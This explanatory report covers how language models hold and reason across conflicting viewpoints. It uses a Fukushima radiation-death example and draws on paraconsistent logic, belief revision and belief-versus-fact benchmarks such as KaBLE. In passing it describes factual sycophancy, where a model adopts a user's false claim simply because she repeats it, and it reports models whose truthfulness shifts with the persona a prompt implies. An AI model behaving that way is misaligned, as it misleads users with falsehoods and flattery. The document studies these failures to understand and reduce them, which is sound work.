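# Language models that hold and reason across conflicting viewpoints, and their resistance to misinformation

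## What it means for a language model to hold a viewpoint

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People bring these assistants disagreements as well as questions of fact. They ask an assistant to word their own opinion better, explain what the other side could be thinking, or decide who is right. A model that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the others. For example, a model that writes fluently from any position might start asserting whichever one it wrote from last, and a model that only gives its own view is little help to someone trying to understand an opponent.

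A viewpoint is a connected set of claims and values that a person or group uses to answer questions. Because these are connected, if you know that somebody thinks nuclear waste wrongs future generations, you can make a decent guess at whether she would support reopening a closed reactor, even if she has never mentioned it. A model holds a viewpoint, in the sense used here, when it can answer new questions as a person with that viewpoint would, whether or not it presents the viewpoint as correct.

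### One user, three requests

A user might oppose nuclear power for three reasons. She thinks that people alive now have no right to leave radioactive waste to generations who cannot object, that nuclear electricity costs more than the alternatives, and that radiation from the Fukushima accident of March 2011 has killed thousands of people. The first reason is a value, the second is a claim on which the evidence is disputed, and the third is false.

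The false claim needs some care because it is close to a true one. UNSCEAR, the UN committee that reviews the health effects of radiation, estimated that adult evacuees received average doses of at most about 6 millisieverts in the first year, compared with the 2.2 or so that people in Japan get each year from natural sources. When the committee launched its latest full report on the accident, its chair said no harm to Fukushima residents' health directly attributable to radiation had been documented, according to the UN Information Service (2021). The Japanese government has attributed one worker's death, from lung cancer, to radiation, according to Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?*

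But thousands did die, so the user has the order of magnitude about right even though the cause is wrong. Fukushima Prefecture's *Damage caused by the earthquake and tsunami* lists 2,350 "disaster-related deaths" as of November 2025, meaning deaths from indirect causes such as stress and declining health during life as an evacuee. That count misses some deaths, because authorities include a death only if the bereaved family applies for condolence money and receives it, as Jiji Press' *15 Years On, Japan Still Struggles with Disaster-Related Deaths* (2026) explains. It may also include deaths that the nuclear evacuation didn't cause, since Our World in Data warns that nobody can completely separate the evacuation's indirect deaths from those of the earthquake and tsunami.

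Not everyone accepts the official account of the radiation either. In *UNSCEAR 2020 Annual Report*, a response from the Japanese group CNIC, Kataoka calls the committee's assessment "unilateral". Scientific American's *Computer Model Predicts Fewer Than 200 Deaths from Fukushima Radiation* describes a modelling study that disputed the prediction of no long-term deaths, with a best estimate of 130. UNSCEAR itself stresses that "no discernible increase" in cancer means any extra cases would be too few to show up against the normal rate, not that there is no risk. An assistant that told this user "radiation killed nobody" would be overclaiming, but "thousands" is still far too high, even by the modelling study's estimate.

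Suppose she asks the assistant to state her case. It should give all three reasons, in an order and with a weight she would recognise, including the radiation claim, which it should make clear is hers. If she wants the text for a letter to a newspaper, the assistant should also tell her that the evidence does not support this claim and offer her the evacuation deaths instead. Her argument loses little by the change. An essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted in Salisbury CND's *15-year anniversary of the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2026), bases a serious anti-nuclear argument on those deaths. It argues that saying no one died from radiation hides the ill and elderly people who died because they had to be moved.

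Next she asks for the opposing case. A supporter of nuclear power would start with fossil fuels, whose air pollution kills millions of people every year, while nuclear power's death rate is roughly the same as that of most renewables, according to Our World in Data. A supporter can also appeal to her concern for future generations, since they would inherit a hotter climate too. The supporter would dispute what the cost comparison includes, and might blame the Fukushima evacuation deaths on the scale of the evacuation, which moved more than 160,000 people, rather than on the reactors. The assistant should write a case that a supporter would endorse, without slipping in rebuttals or repeating supporters' errors. For example, some supporters say the accident killed no one, which is about as misleading as the user's claim.

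Finally she asks what is true. The assistant should say that the claim about radiation deaths is false and give the related fact. On cost, it should report the dispute and explain what the disagreement depends on. No measurement will settle the question of duties to future generations, but the assistant can explain what follows from her value and what competes with it, without choosing between them.

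### How predicting text teaches a model many viewpoints

A language model's positions on topics such as nuclear power come from training, not from a programmed list. In pre-training, the first and largest phase, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. Formally, it learns a probability $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$ for each possible next token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. The text comes from a huge number of people who disagree with one another, and most of it isn't labeled to show who holds which view.

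*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gave an early and clear argument for why a model trained on many people's writing can learn distinct viewpoints rather than only a blend of everyone's opinions. The training corpus as a whole is incoherent, but each document mostly has one author, with one set of beliefs. A model that can infer from the opening lines what sort of author is writing will predict the rest better. For example, to continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is", it helps to have some idea of what else someone who believes this would believe.

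Andreas tested this with an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions $\mathcal{A}$, one third believe a different set $\mathcal{B}$, and one third believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and consists of ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without indicating who wrote each one. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an $\mathcal{A}$-author, 33% with a $\mathcal{B}$-author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything. A simple linear classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article.

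If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, that figure means the network had extracted practically all the information in the text about its author. Even a perfect reasoner would sometimes go wrong, because an author who believes everything will by chance draw all five propositions from the same set one time in 16. Such authors write a third of the articles, so a perfect reasoner would err on one article in 48 and be right 98% of the time.

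Andreas could also steer the network by starting it from the average internal state for $\mathcal{A}$-articles, which made it produce $\mathcal{A}$-type text 89% of the time. The network has no position of its own about the toy world, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next. Andreas concludes the same about real models of this kind, arguing that there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about a given proposition, only the beliefs of whichever author it is imitating at the moment.

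Real text is far messier, and Andreas cautions that the models of 2022 only approximated this picture. One result in the survey bears directly on misinformation. Researchers compiled questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a neutral introduction, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The share rose to 58% when the introduction attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these introductions contained any information about the test questions. The same network answered more or less truthfully depending on whose answers it was in effect predicting.

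### One character out of many

After pre-training, a language model will continue any text in any voice. To turn it into an assistant, developers first give it a script containing a description of a helpful AI, some sample dialogue, and then the user's message. The model fills in the AI's reply. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing this as role play, in which the model produces what the character in the script would plausibly say.

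Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot is only partly like an actor, because an actor knows the part in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks for the answer, it names something that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The chatbot did not commit to one object at the start, and each reply narrowed the range of candidates. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is likewise a range of possible characters, which the conversation keeps narrowing and can also push in a direction the chatbot's designers did not intend.

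Their paper deals mainly with models before further training, which developers now do a great deal of. In this post-training, they adjust the model to make the assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless, often by having people rate them. This gives the character its settled manner and also builds in somebody's judgement about what a good answer is. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the raters often have little say in that judgement, since project managers and clients choose which values take priority.

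Post-training can reduce the variety of opinions a model expresses. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to American opinion-poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. One model trained on human feedback gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no real group of any size would. The researchers then tried to give the models a group's viewpoint in three ways: with an answer to an earlier survey question, with a short biographical statement, and with an instruction to pretend to belong to the group. Most models' answers moved modestly towards the group's. Those models are several generations old, so the numbers are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment shows that a model's default opinions and its ability to adopt other people's need to be measured separately.

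*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, gives the fullest recent account of an idea it credits to Andreas, Shanahan and others. The idea is that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Part of the paper's evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to being the Assistant. The same direction exists before post-training, when it corresponds to helpful, professional humans. Pushing the activity the opposite way makes the model lose track of being an AI assistant, and some ordinary conversations, such as emotional ones, cause a milder drift.

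If this account is right, the other characters remain in the model after post-training, which is why an assistant can argue both for and against nuclear power. It also means that the conversation can weaken the character that tells our user the truth about Fukushima. Marks and colleagues do not claim the account is complete. They leave open whether anything in the model besides the Assistant pursues goals, and they admit that current tools for examining networks may be better at finding what post-training reused than what it created.

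### What is in the weights and what is in the context

A language model draws on two sources, its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers learned in training, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the text the model is given when it answers, including the conversation, any documents, and stored notes about the user.

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that was trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and has no internet access or way to find out the date. When asked for the current champions, it answers France, who won in 2018. If the prompt includes a news report about the 2022 final, the model can answer correctly, even though its weights haven't changed.

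In the nuclear example, the gist of UNSCEAR's findings is probably in the weights of any recent model, because so many people have written about them. The prefecture's latest count may be available to the model only if someone supplies the page, and the user's opinions can come only from the context. The context can therefore contain both evidence about the world and evidence about what someone thinks, sometimes in the same sentence. If a user writes "Thousands died from the radiation", that is excellent evidence of the user's viewpoint but very poor evidence of what happened at Fukushima. The weights also mix facts with falsehoods, because the model learned from conspiracy forums as well as encyclopedias.

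### Attributing, endorsing and stated belief

A language model attributes a claim when it says that someone holds it, without saying that it is true, and endorses a claim when it states it as true in its own voice. One sample in Andreas does both. The text describes a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber in front of Pat, who has never seen this done. The model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and then that Pat is wrong and the two fall together.

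It is not always easy to tell whether a model is stating its own view or one attributed to someone else. If a user asks for an essay against nuclear power, the essay will assert its claims without putting "you believe" in front of them. Only the request shows that the model is arguing a position it was given, so anyone who reads the essay without the request will miss this. "The model's own voice" therefore means the Assistant answering when neither the request nor the wording attributes the view to someone else.

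A stated belief is the answer a model gives when asked whether a claim is true or right. The term does not assume inner conviction, because researchers disagree about how to speak of a model's beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues hold that it makes little sense to speak literally of a dialogue agent's beliefs, because the model has no true voice underneath the roles it plays. Marks and colleagues speak of the Assistant's beliefs as one would those of a character in a novel, but warn against ascribing them to the network. Experimenters can measure stated beliefs without settling this disagreement, by recording and counting answers and comparing them across different wordings and conversations. If a model's answer flips with the wording, its stated belief is unstable, whether or not the model has any inner conviction.

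Misinformation is false or misleading material, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The user's radiation claim qualifies even though she is sincere. Leaving intent out of the definition is convenient when the source is a person and almost unavoidable when it is a model. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model cannot literally lie or be honestly mistaken, but its false statements still mislead readers.

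### Five abilities to examine

The three requests require different abilities, and a model may be much better at some than at others. Separation is keeping what the model attributes to others apart from what it endorses. The assistant fails at this if it writes the user's case and then, two questions later, mentions the thousands of radiation deaths as a fact. Fidelity is stating a viewpoint as its holders would, with their reasons and emphasis, so that the nuclear engineer and the anti-nuclear campaigner would each accept the account of their own view. Balance is presenting the reasonable positions fairly where a question is open, as with cost and duties to the future, and not treating a claim as open when the evidence has settled it.

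The other two abilities concern behavior over time. Reliability for the user means that she can count on certain things staying the same, whichever side she last asked the assistant to argue and however much it has stored about her opinions. Warranted change of mind means that the model revises an answer when it gets a good reason to, such as a new UNSCEAR report with higher dose estimates. If the user only repeats her claim more firmly, without offering support, and the model adopts it, researchers call this factual sycophancy.

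## How opposing claims can be kept without contradiction

An assistant that has written out both the user's case and the nuclear supporter's case has two incompatible claims in its context: that radiation from Fukushima killed thousands of people, and that it did not. People handle such conflicts whenever they read two newspapers that disagree. But in standard logic, a set of statements that contains a contradiction is useless. Logicians have found ways around this problem, and their methods are a good guide to what a model has to keep track of.

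### Why one contradiction spoils everything

Write $p$ for "radiation from Fukushima killed thousands" and $\neg p$ for its denial. Suppose a single store holds both, with no note of who said which. Let $q$ be any statement at all, such as "the Fukushima plant burned coal". Then:

1. $p$ (from the store)
2. $\neg p$ (from the store)
3. $p$ or $q$ (from 1, because if $p$ is true then at least one of the two is)
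4. $q$ (from 2 and 3, because one of the two is true and it isn't $p$)

Each step looks harmless, and the same steps would prove that the plant did not burn coal. Logicians call this explosion. William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996). A logic that blocks explosion is called paraconsistent. Using one doesn't require believing that any contradiction is true, since it only governs what to infer from inconsistent information. A computer can't just delete the contradictions first, because no general procedure finds them all.

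If a language model holds both $p$ and $\neg p$ and nothing marks where each came from, it can use either as a premise, and its answer depends on which one the wording of the question happens to bring up. This failure is milder than the one in classical logic, where any conclusion follows from a contradiction, but it is more realistic for a language model, which is not a theorem prover.

### Recording who holds what

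The simplest way to avoid contradiction is to attach each claim to its holder. Let $B_U\,p$ mean "the user believes $p$" and $B_S\,\neg p$ mean "the supporter believes not $p$". Both can be true at once, because the first contradicts only "the user does not believe $p$", which nobody has claimed.

The four-step argument now fails at step 4. If the user draws obvious consequences, we can get from $B_U\,p$ to $B_U\,(p \text{ or } q)$. But step 4 also requires the user to believe $\neg p$, and only the supporter believes that.

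This leaves two problems. If a person contradicts herself, the explosion happens within her own set of beliefs. The store also now contains facts about what people believe but none about Fukushima, since $B_U\,p$ does not imply $p$.

### Jaśkowski's discussion

The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski started from an argument between several people. In *A propositional calculus for inconsistent deductive systems* (1948), he looked for a logic that was intuitive and rich enough for practical inference, but in which a contradiction would not always imply every statement. His solution, quoted at length in De Martin Polo's *Discussive Logic*, was to read every claim as if it began "in accordance with the opinion of one of the participants in the discussion". Jaśkowski compared this to how an impartial arbiter would understand the participants, which is close to the assistant's position.

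In symbols, a claim $p$ becomes $\Diamond p$, "possibly $p$". We can picture each participant as a possible world where everything they say is true, so $\Diamond p$ means $p$ is true in at least one of these worlds. Then $\Diamond p$ and $\Diamond \neg p$ can both be true without implying $\Diamond(p \wedge \neg p)$, because no single participant holds both $p$ and $\neg p$.

More generally, we can't join claims from different speakers with "and". Suppose the user says radiation killed thousands and defends the scale of the Fukushima evacuation, while the supporter thinks the evacuation was larger than necessary. Joining one claim from each gives "radiation killed thousands, and the evacuation was larger than necessary", a peculiar position that nobody in the discussion holds.

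Discussion would be pointless if different people's claims could never be combined, so Jaśkowski also changed the meaning of "if". He read "if $p$ then $q$" as "if somebody here holds $p$, then $q$", or $\Diamond p \supset q$. The supporter can then respond to the user's claim without accepting it, by saying, "If anyone here thinks radiation killed thousands, we should look at the dose figures." Since the user does think so, it follows on the supporter's view that they should look at the dose figures.

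In this first system, two contradictory claims joined by the ordinary "and" still implied every statement. Jaśkowski therefore defined a new "and" in a 1949 note, $p \wedge \Diamond q$, meaning "$p$, and somebody holds $q$".

In discussive logic, the symbol $\Diamond$ records that somebody holds a claim but not who holds it. This is a large gap for an assistant, because if a user asks for her own case, the assistant cannot tell from the logic which claims are hers.

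### Belnap's computer

In the 1970s the American logician Nuel Belnap considered a computer that answers questions using information from several informants. Each informant calls a basic claim true, calls it false, or says nothing about it. The computer then gives the claim one of four values, which Ciucci and Dubois (2017) define by what the computer "has been told" about the claim: true and never false, false and never true, both, or neither.

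With the user and a nuclear supporter as the informants, the values could come out like this:

| Claim | User | Supporter | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation from the accident killed thousands | true | false | told both |
| Nuclear electricity costs more than the alternatives | true | false | told both |
| The evacuation was larger than necessary | false | true | told both |
| We have no right to leave waste to people who cannot object | true | silent | told true |
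| The accident led to no deaths, even indirectly | false | false | told false |
| The closed reactor nearest the user is safe to reopen | silent | silent | told neither |

The value of a compound claim follows from the values of its parts. "Not A" swaps told true and told false. "A and B" is told true if both parts are, and told false if either part is. "A or B" is told true if either part is, and told false only if both are. In "radiation killed thousands, and the nearest reactor is safe to reopen", somebody has denied the first part, so the whole is told false. Nobody has asserted the second part, so the whole is not also told true. The truth table in TPTP's *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic* gives the same result.

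These rules stop the explosion at step 4. Suppose $p$ has been told both true and false, and $q$, the coal claim, has been told only false. Then "$p$ or $q$" and $\neg p$ have both been told true, but $q$ has not. Inferring $q$ from "$p$ or $q$" and $\neg p$ assumes that the denial of $p$ rules $p$ out, which it doesn't when informants conflict.

The values are much less useful for deciding what to tell the user. The radiation claim and the cost claim have the same value, though the evidence has settled the first and not the second. The claim about future generations is "told true" only because the supporter didn't address it. Adding UNSCEAR as a third informant would not change the value in the first row, because the value depends on whether any informant denied the claim, not on how many did.

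The rules also give the wrong result for the peculiar position from Jaśkowski's discussion. Each of its two halves is marked "told both", meaning it has been both asserted and denied, so the rules mark their conjunction the same way. That implies somebody asserted the conjunction, but the user would deny the second half and the supporter would deny the first, so both would deny the whole.

Ciucci and Dubois (2019), in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information*, keep each informant's full set of claims and check what each set implies on its own. In their example, the first source denies $b$, the second denies $a$, and the third asserts both. The sources conflict over both $a$ and $b$, but "$a$ and not $b$" is rejected because no single source implies it and two imply its denial. Ciucci and Dubois write, "we do not solve inconsistency,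 we only confine it to some conclusions". Other methods discard some claims to merge the sources into one consistent account, whereas this framework discards only redundant claims.

Summaries make the loss worse. If one Belnap computer reports that a claim has been told true only, and another reports that it has been told both true and false, a computer that receives these reports loses information by recording only "both". It needs 16 values to handle such reports, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*. Similarly, an assistant that reads "experts disagree about the Fukushima deaths" in a news summary can't tell from it who disagrees, or about which deaths.

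### One mind in fragments

So far each informant has been consistent, but one person can also hold beliefs that conflict. In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis recalls once thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He did not go on to believe everything as a result. His beliefs were in overlapping fragments, each consistent, and he drew on different fragments in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.

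On this account, something is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. Each of the three beliefs passes this test, but their conjunction does not. Lewis says we avoid trouble by not reasoning from mixtures of fragments. He rejects using Belnap's values to describe what is true according to an inconsistent body of information because the rule for "and" fails there in the same way.

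Lewis also mentions a stricter notion, under which a claim counts only if it is true according to every fragment. An assistant can apply both notions to the people in a dispute, instead of to one mind, to make two useful lists, one of the claims that any of them holds and one of the claims that they all accept.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes how Robert Stalnaker used fragmentation to help explain why people fail to draw conclusions that follow from their beliefs. The premises may be in separate belief states. Suppose our user distrusts UN bodies on radiation but cites one on climate change. To speak for her faithfully, an assistant should neither assume that she has noticed the tension nor resolve it for her.

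Fragments in one mind should be handled differently from disagreement between people. When Lewis noticed that his beliefs conflicted, he revised them and concluded that the street and the railroad both run roughly northeast-southwest. An assistant should do the same if its own answers about Fukushima vary with the phrasing of the question. It should not reconcile the views of the user and the supporter in this way, because they really do disagree.

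### Keeping a conflict or resolving it

The standard theory of how to resolve a conflict is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents someone's beliefs as a set $K$ that already contains everything that follows from it. To revise $K$ by a new claim $p$, one first removes $\neg p$, along with enough other beliefs that $\neg p$ no longer follows, and then adds $p$:

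$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

A contradiction can usually be removed by giving up any one of several sets of beliefs. One version of the theory ranks beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry and gives up the least useful first.

The result of revising beliefs by a sentence $p$ must contain $p$, a condition called Success, and must be consistent if $p$ is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes Success as the most controversial of the basic conditions, since a reasonable person might find some claims too implausible to accept. Success would be disastrous for a chatbot that revised its beliefs by each sentence the user typed, because rationality would then require factual sycophancy. If the user typed "thousands died from the radiation", the chatbot would have to accept the claim and give up UNSCEAR's findings.

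Some versions of the theory can reject an input. But much of the trouble goes away if the input is only that the user believes thousands died. That doesn't conflict with anything the assistant believes about Fukushima, so the assistant can add it without removing anything. Revision is still the right model when the assistant has good reason to change its mind.

### Two probabilities, and leakage between them

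Beliefs come in degrees, and the same separation works with probabilities. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn Lewis's idea into a theory in which a state of mind is a family of probability assignments, each governing a different kind of choice. To represent other people's viewpoints, an assistant needs at least two sorts of probability:

- $P(\text{answer} \mid \text{viewpoint } v)$, the probability that someone with viewpoint $v$ would give a certain answer
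- $P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{evidence } e)$, the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence

For the radiation claim and our user, the first might be 95% and the second 2%. The two figures don't conflict because they are about different things.

It is easy to confuse them in a model that has learned to predict text. Suppose such a model assigns equal probability to the author being an opponent of nuclear power, who would assert the claim 95% of the time, and a supporter, who would assert it 5% of the time. It should predict the claim with probability $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.5$. That 50% reflects uncertainty about the author, and would be a poor estimate of the probability that the claim about Fukushima is true.

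Leakage is the influence of an attributed view on what the model endorses, beyond what the evidence given for that view warrants. For a view that pulls the model's estimate upwards, we can measure it as

$$L = q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{warranted}}$$

where $q_{\text{after}}$ is the probability the model gives the claim in its own voice after handling the view, and $q_{\text{warranted}}$ is the probability it should give.

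Suppose the assistant knows what the user thinks and gives the radiation claim a 2% probability of being true. She asks for a letter stating her case, and the assistant writes one. She then asks whether the claim is true, and the assistant gives it a 12% probability. Writing the letter produced no evidence about radiation, so the estimate should still be 2%, and the leakage is 10 percentage points.

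Suppose she had also attached a new dose study that should raise the probability to 8%. If the assistant says 12%, the study justifies 6 points of the 10-point rise, and the other 4 are leakage. If the assistant stays at 2%, $L$ is negative because it has ignored evidence it should have used, although an experimenter who measured only movement would give it the best score.

The probability that the evidence warrants is usually hard to know, so the cleanest tests add no evidence. Values need a different measure, because evidence can't determine the probability that leaving waste to future generations is wrong. For values, an experimenter can count how often the model states the value as its own before and after it writes the case the user requested, and check that the request contained no new argument.

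### Five requirements for a model

The following list describes what a model must be able to do, but not where in the network it might do it. The list is an inference from the work of these logicians and philosophers, who were not writing about language models and did not propose it as a standard.

1. Index each claim to its holder. "Somebody thinks so" is enough to prevent an explosion, but not to write this user's letter.
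2. Reason within one view at a time. When the assistant works out what the user would say about a new reactor design, every premise should be hers, or something she would accept.
3. Compare views without merging them. The assistant has to find where the user and the supporter clash and what they share, such as concern for future generations. Jaśkowski's second "and" is a model for this, since it reports one view from inside another.
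4. Keep a separate assessment of what is true. Belnap's values show why, because they cannot distinguish a settled claim that somebody denies from one that is really in dispute.
5. Remember where each claim came from. This is different from knowing who holds it. The user may believe the radiation claim because of an article, and ten articles may all rest on one report. If the report is withdrawn, the assistant needs to know which of its own statements depended on it.

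A model that handles the first three perfectly could still be an excellent debating coach with no idea what happened at Fukushima.

### Committing to an answer

The main objection to this approach is that a system that attributes every claim to a source may never commit to an answer. If asked whether radiation killed thousands at Fukushima, it could reply that the user believes so, that UNSCEAR found no documented harm to residents, and that CNIC criticises UNSCEAR. That reply would be accurate but would not answer the question. Adding the assistant's own assessment might not help if it is treated as just another attributed view, "according to the assistant".

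The assistant's assessment is used differently from the other entries. The assistant uses the user's view to write her letter and the supporter's view to write the reply to it. When the user asks what is true, the assistant should answer from its own assessment and say, without attributing the claim to anyone, that the evidence does not support thousands of radiation deaths. That assessment may be mistaken, as anyone's may. But as Lewis remarked of bodies of information, if it is mostly correct, what is true according to it is a good, though fallible, guide to what is true.

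I think this reply succeeds for questions of fact, but it depends heavily on the fourth requirement, and none of discussive logic, Belnap's values or fragmentation provides a method for forming a good assessment.

Cost and duties to future generations are open questions, so on these the assistant can just report who holds which view and why. The objection does apply to an assistant that answers the radiation question the same way, because it would be using attribution to avoid saying something it has good grounds to say.

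## Telling what a person believes from what is true

Suppose our user writes, "I believe radiation from Fukushima killed thousands", and later asks the assistant what she believes about the accident. Answering requires no knowledge of radiation. The assistant only needs to have attributed the claim to her, which is the first requirement of any scheme for keeping opposing claims apart. Yet models get such questions wrong surprisingly often, and researchers disagree about why.

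### The KaBLE benchmark

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested 24 models on KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark of 13 tasks with 1,000 questions each. Half the questions are about true statements and half are about false ones.

The tasks use the same statements in different kinds of question. For example, let $p$ be the false statement "cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis". Some questions are about the fact: "I believe that $p$. Is it true that $p$?" Others are about the belief: "I believe that $p$. Do I believe that $p$?", or "Mary believes that $p$. Does Mary believe that $p$?" A third group nests one person's knowledge inside another's, as in "James knows that Mary knows that $p$". The model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". If the question is whether someone holds the belief just stated, the right answer is always "yes",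 whether or not $p$ is true.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, gives the full results. Every model in the study was worse at confirming that the user held a belief when the belief was false. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 98.2% of the time for true beliefs and 64.4% of the time for false ones. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, the rate fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

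Models are better at acknowledging a false belief when it belongs to someone other than the user. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, according to Nature Asia's press release on the paper (2025). When the belief belonged to a third person, the same models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% for false beliefs. For older models, the figures were 38.6% for the user's beliefs and 15.5% for a third person's.

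The newer models have almost stopped making this mistake about Mary, but they still make it about the user. Becoming much better at spotting falsehoods has done little to change that. When asked whether a false statement was true, older models were right 71.5% of the time and newer ones 91.5%.

### Eighteen ways to state a belief

People don't always say "I believe", so Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, reworded KaBLE's question about the user's own belief using 18 expressions, from "I suppose" and "I was told" to "I seriously doubt". They tested ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. For each expression, they measured the gap, meaning accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false ones.

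The gap was 28 points for "believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain", though the last two express very different degrees of confidence. It was negative for "I seriously doubt". Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that it must, may or must not check the facts before answering. The table gives the ten models' average accuracy in per cent.

| Expression | True claims | False claims | False claims, checking required | False claims, checking forbidden |
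|---|---|---|---|---|
| I vaguely remember | 83.2 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| I believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 86.2 | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| I am 80% confident | 79.0 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
| I seriously doubt | 54.4 | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

All three added sentences remind the model that the question is about the user's stated belief, so clarifying the task can't by itself explain why one helps and another hurts.

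The models' written reasoning supports this. Nguyen and Salim had another model sort 9,000 of these texts by their main strategy, after checking its labels against their own on a smaller sample. In 42.9% of the texts, the model had mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, answers that used this strategy were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for other answers. In one case the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B began, "The question asks if the statement within it is true", corrected both the pope and the Buddhists, and answered no, although the question was about what the user believed.

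How sure the user sounds also matters. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate, and usually over 90%, when the user expressed 0% to 80% confidence. At "100% confident", accuracy on false claims dropped by 18 to 48 points, while accuracy on true claims barely changed. Perhaps models are more likely to check a claim when the user sounds certain than when the user hedges.

### A missing ability or a misread question

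In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the KaBLE study with Suzgun, takes the results to mean that models don't yet have "a complete or consistent mental model" of the user. In the article's example, a user tells ChatGPT that humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction she believes we use. ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the 10% figure is a myth. Zou adds that reasoning models have the same trouble.

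Nguyen and Salim think that the model can tell what the user believes but answers a different question, whether the claim is true. This is the better explanation for most models. A model that couldn't tell what the user believed and guessed among three options would be right about a third of the time. DeepSeek R1 was right only 14.4% of the time, which suggests that it was answering some other question fairly consistently. The near-perfect results for Mary are also hard to explain if the model lacks the ability, because the two questions have the same form.

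The gap reverses and becomes negative for "I seriously doubt". This would happen if a model is judging whether the user is right, since it should then tend to reject doubts about true claims and accept doubts about false ones.

The instruction not to check facts had its largest effect on some of the worst performers. On false claims stated with "I believe", it raised Qwen 3.5 4B from 28% to 90% and the larger Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B from 33% to 96%. One sentence in a prompt is unlikely to have taught these models what a belief is. By contrast, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, may not reliably understand the task. It confirmed only 41% of true beliefs and 25% of false ones, and the instruction raised the latter figure to 66%.

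However, the right answer is always yes, so an instruction that only made models more agreeable would also appear to fix the problem. Nguyen and Salim reordered the options, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word "yes". They address this concern in another experiment, where they reduced the attention a model gives to the claim while it writes its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognising the same claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. A model that had just started answering yes to everything would have lost much more accuracy there. But the other nine models gained little or nothing. Adding a question with the opposite answer, such as "I believe $p$. Do I not believe $p$?", would be easy and useful.

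"I believe $p$. Do I believe $p$?" is also a strange thing to ask, and someone who asked it might well want a second opinion on $p$. The three-way choice also leaves no room for the best reply to our user, which is that she does believe thousands died of radiation, but the evidence doesn't support it. Zou's brain example has neither of these problems, but the model still failed to say what the user believed. Even if the failure is only a misreading, a user who wants the model to report her own opinion shouldn't have to know the sentence that prevents the misreading. Nguyen and Salim point out that the same sentence could also suppress corrections that a misinformed user needs.

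### Stories about false beliefs

KaBLE's questions state what the person believes, but in an older kind of test the model has to infer it from a story. Psychologists have used such stories since the 1980s to find out when children understand that someone can be wrong about the world. In one, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

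Language models began passing false-belief tests some time ago. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories, so that models couldn't have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). But small changes to such stories could still cause errors. In one classic version, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate.

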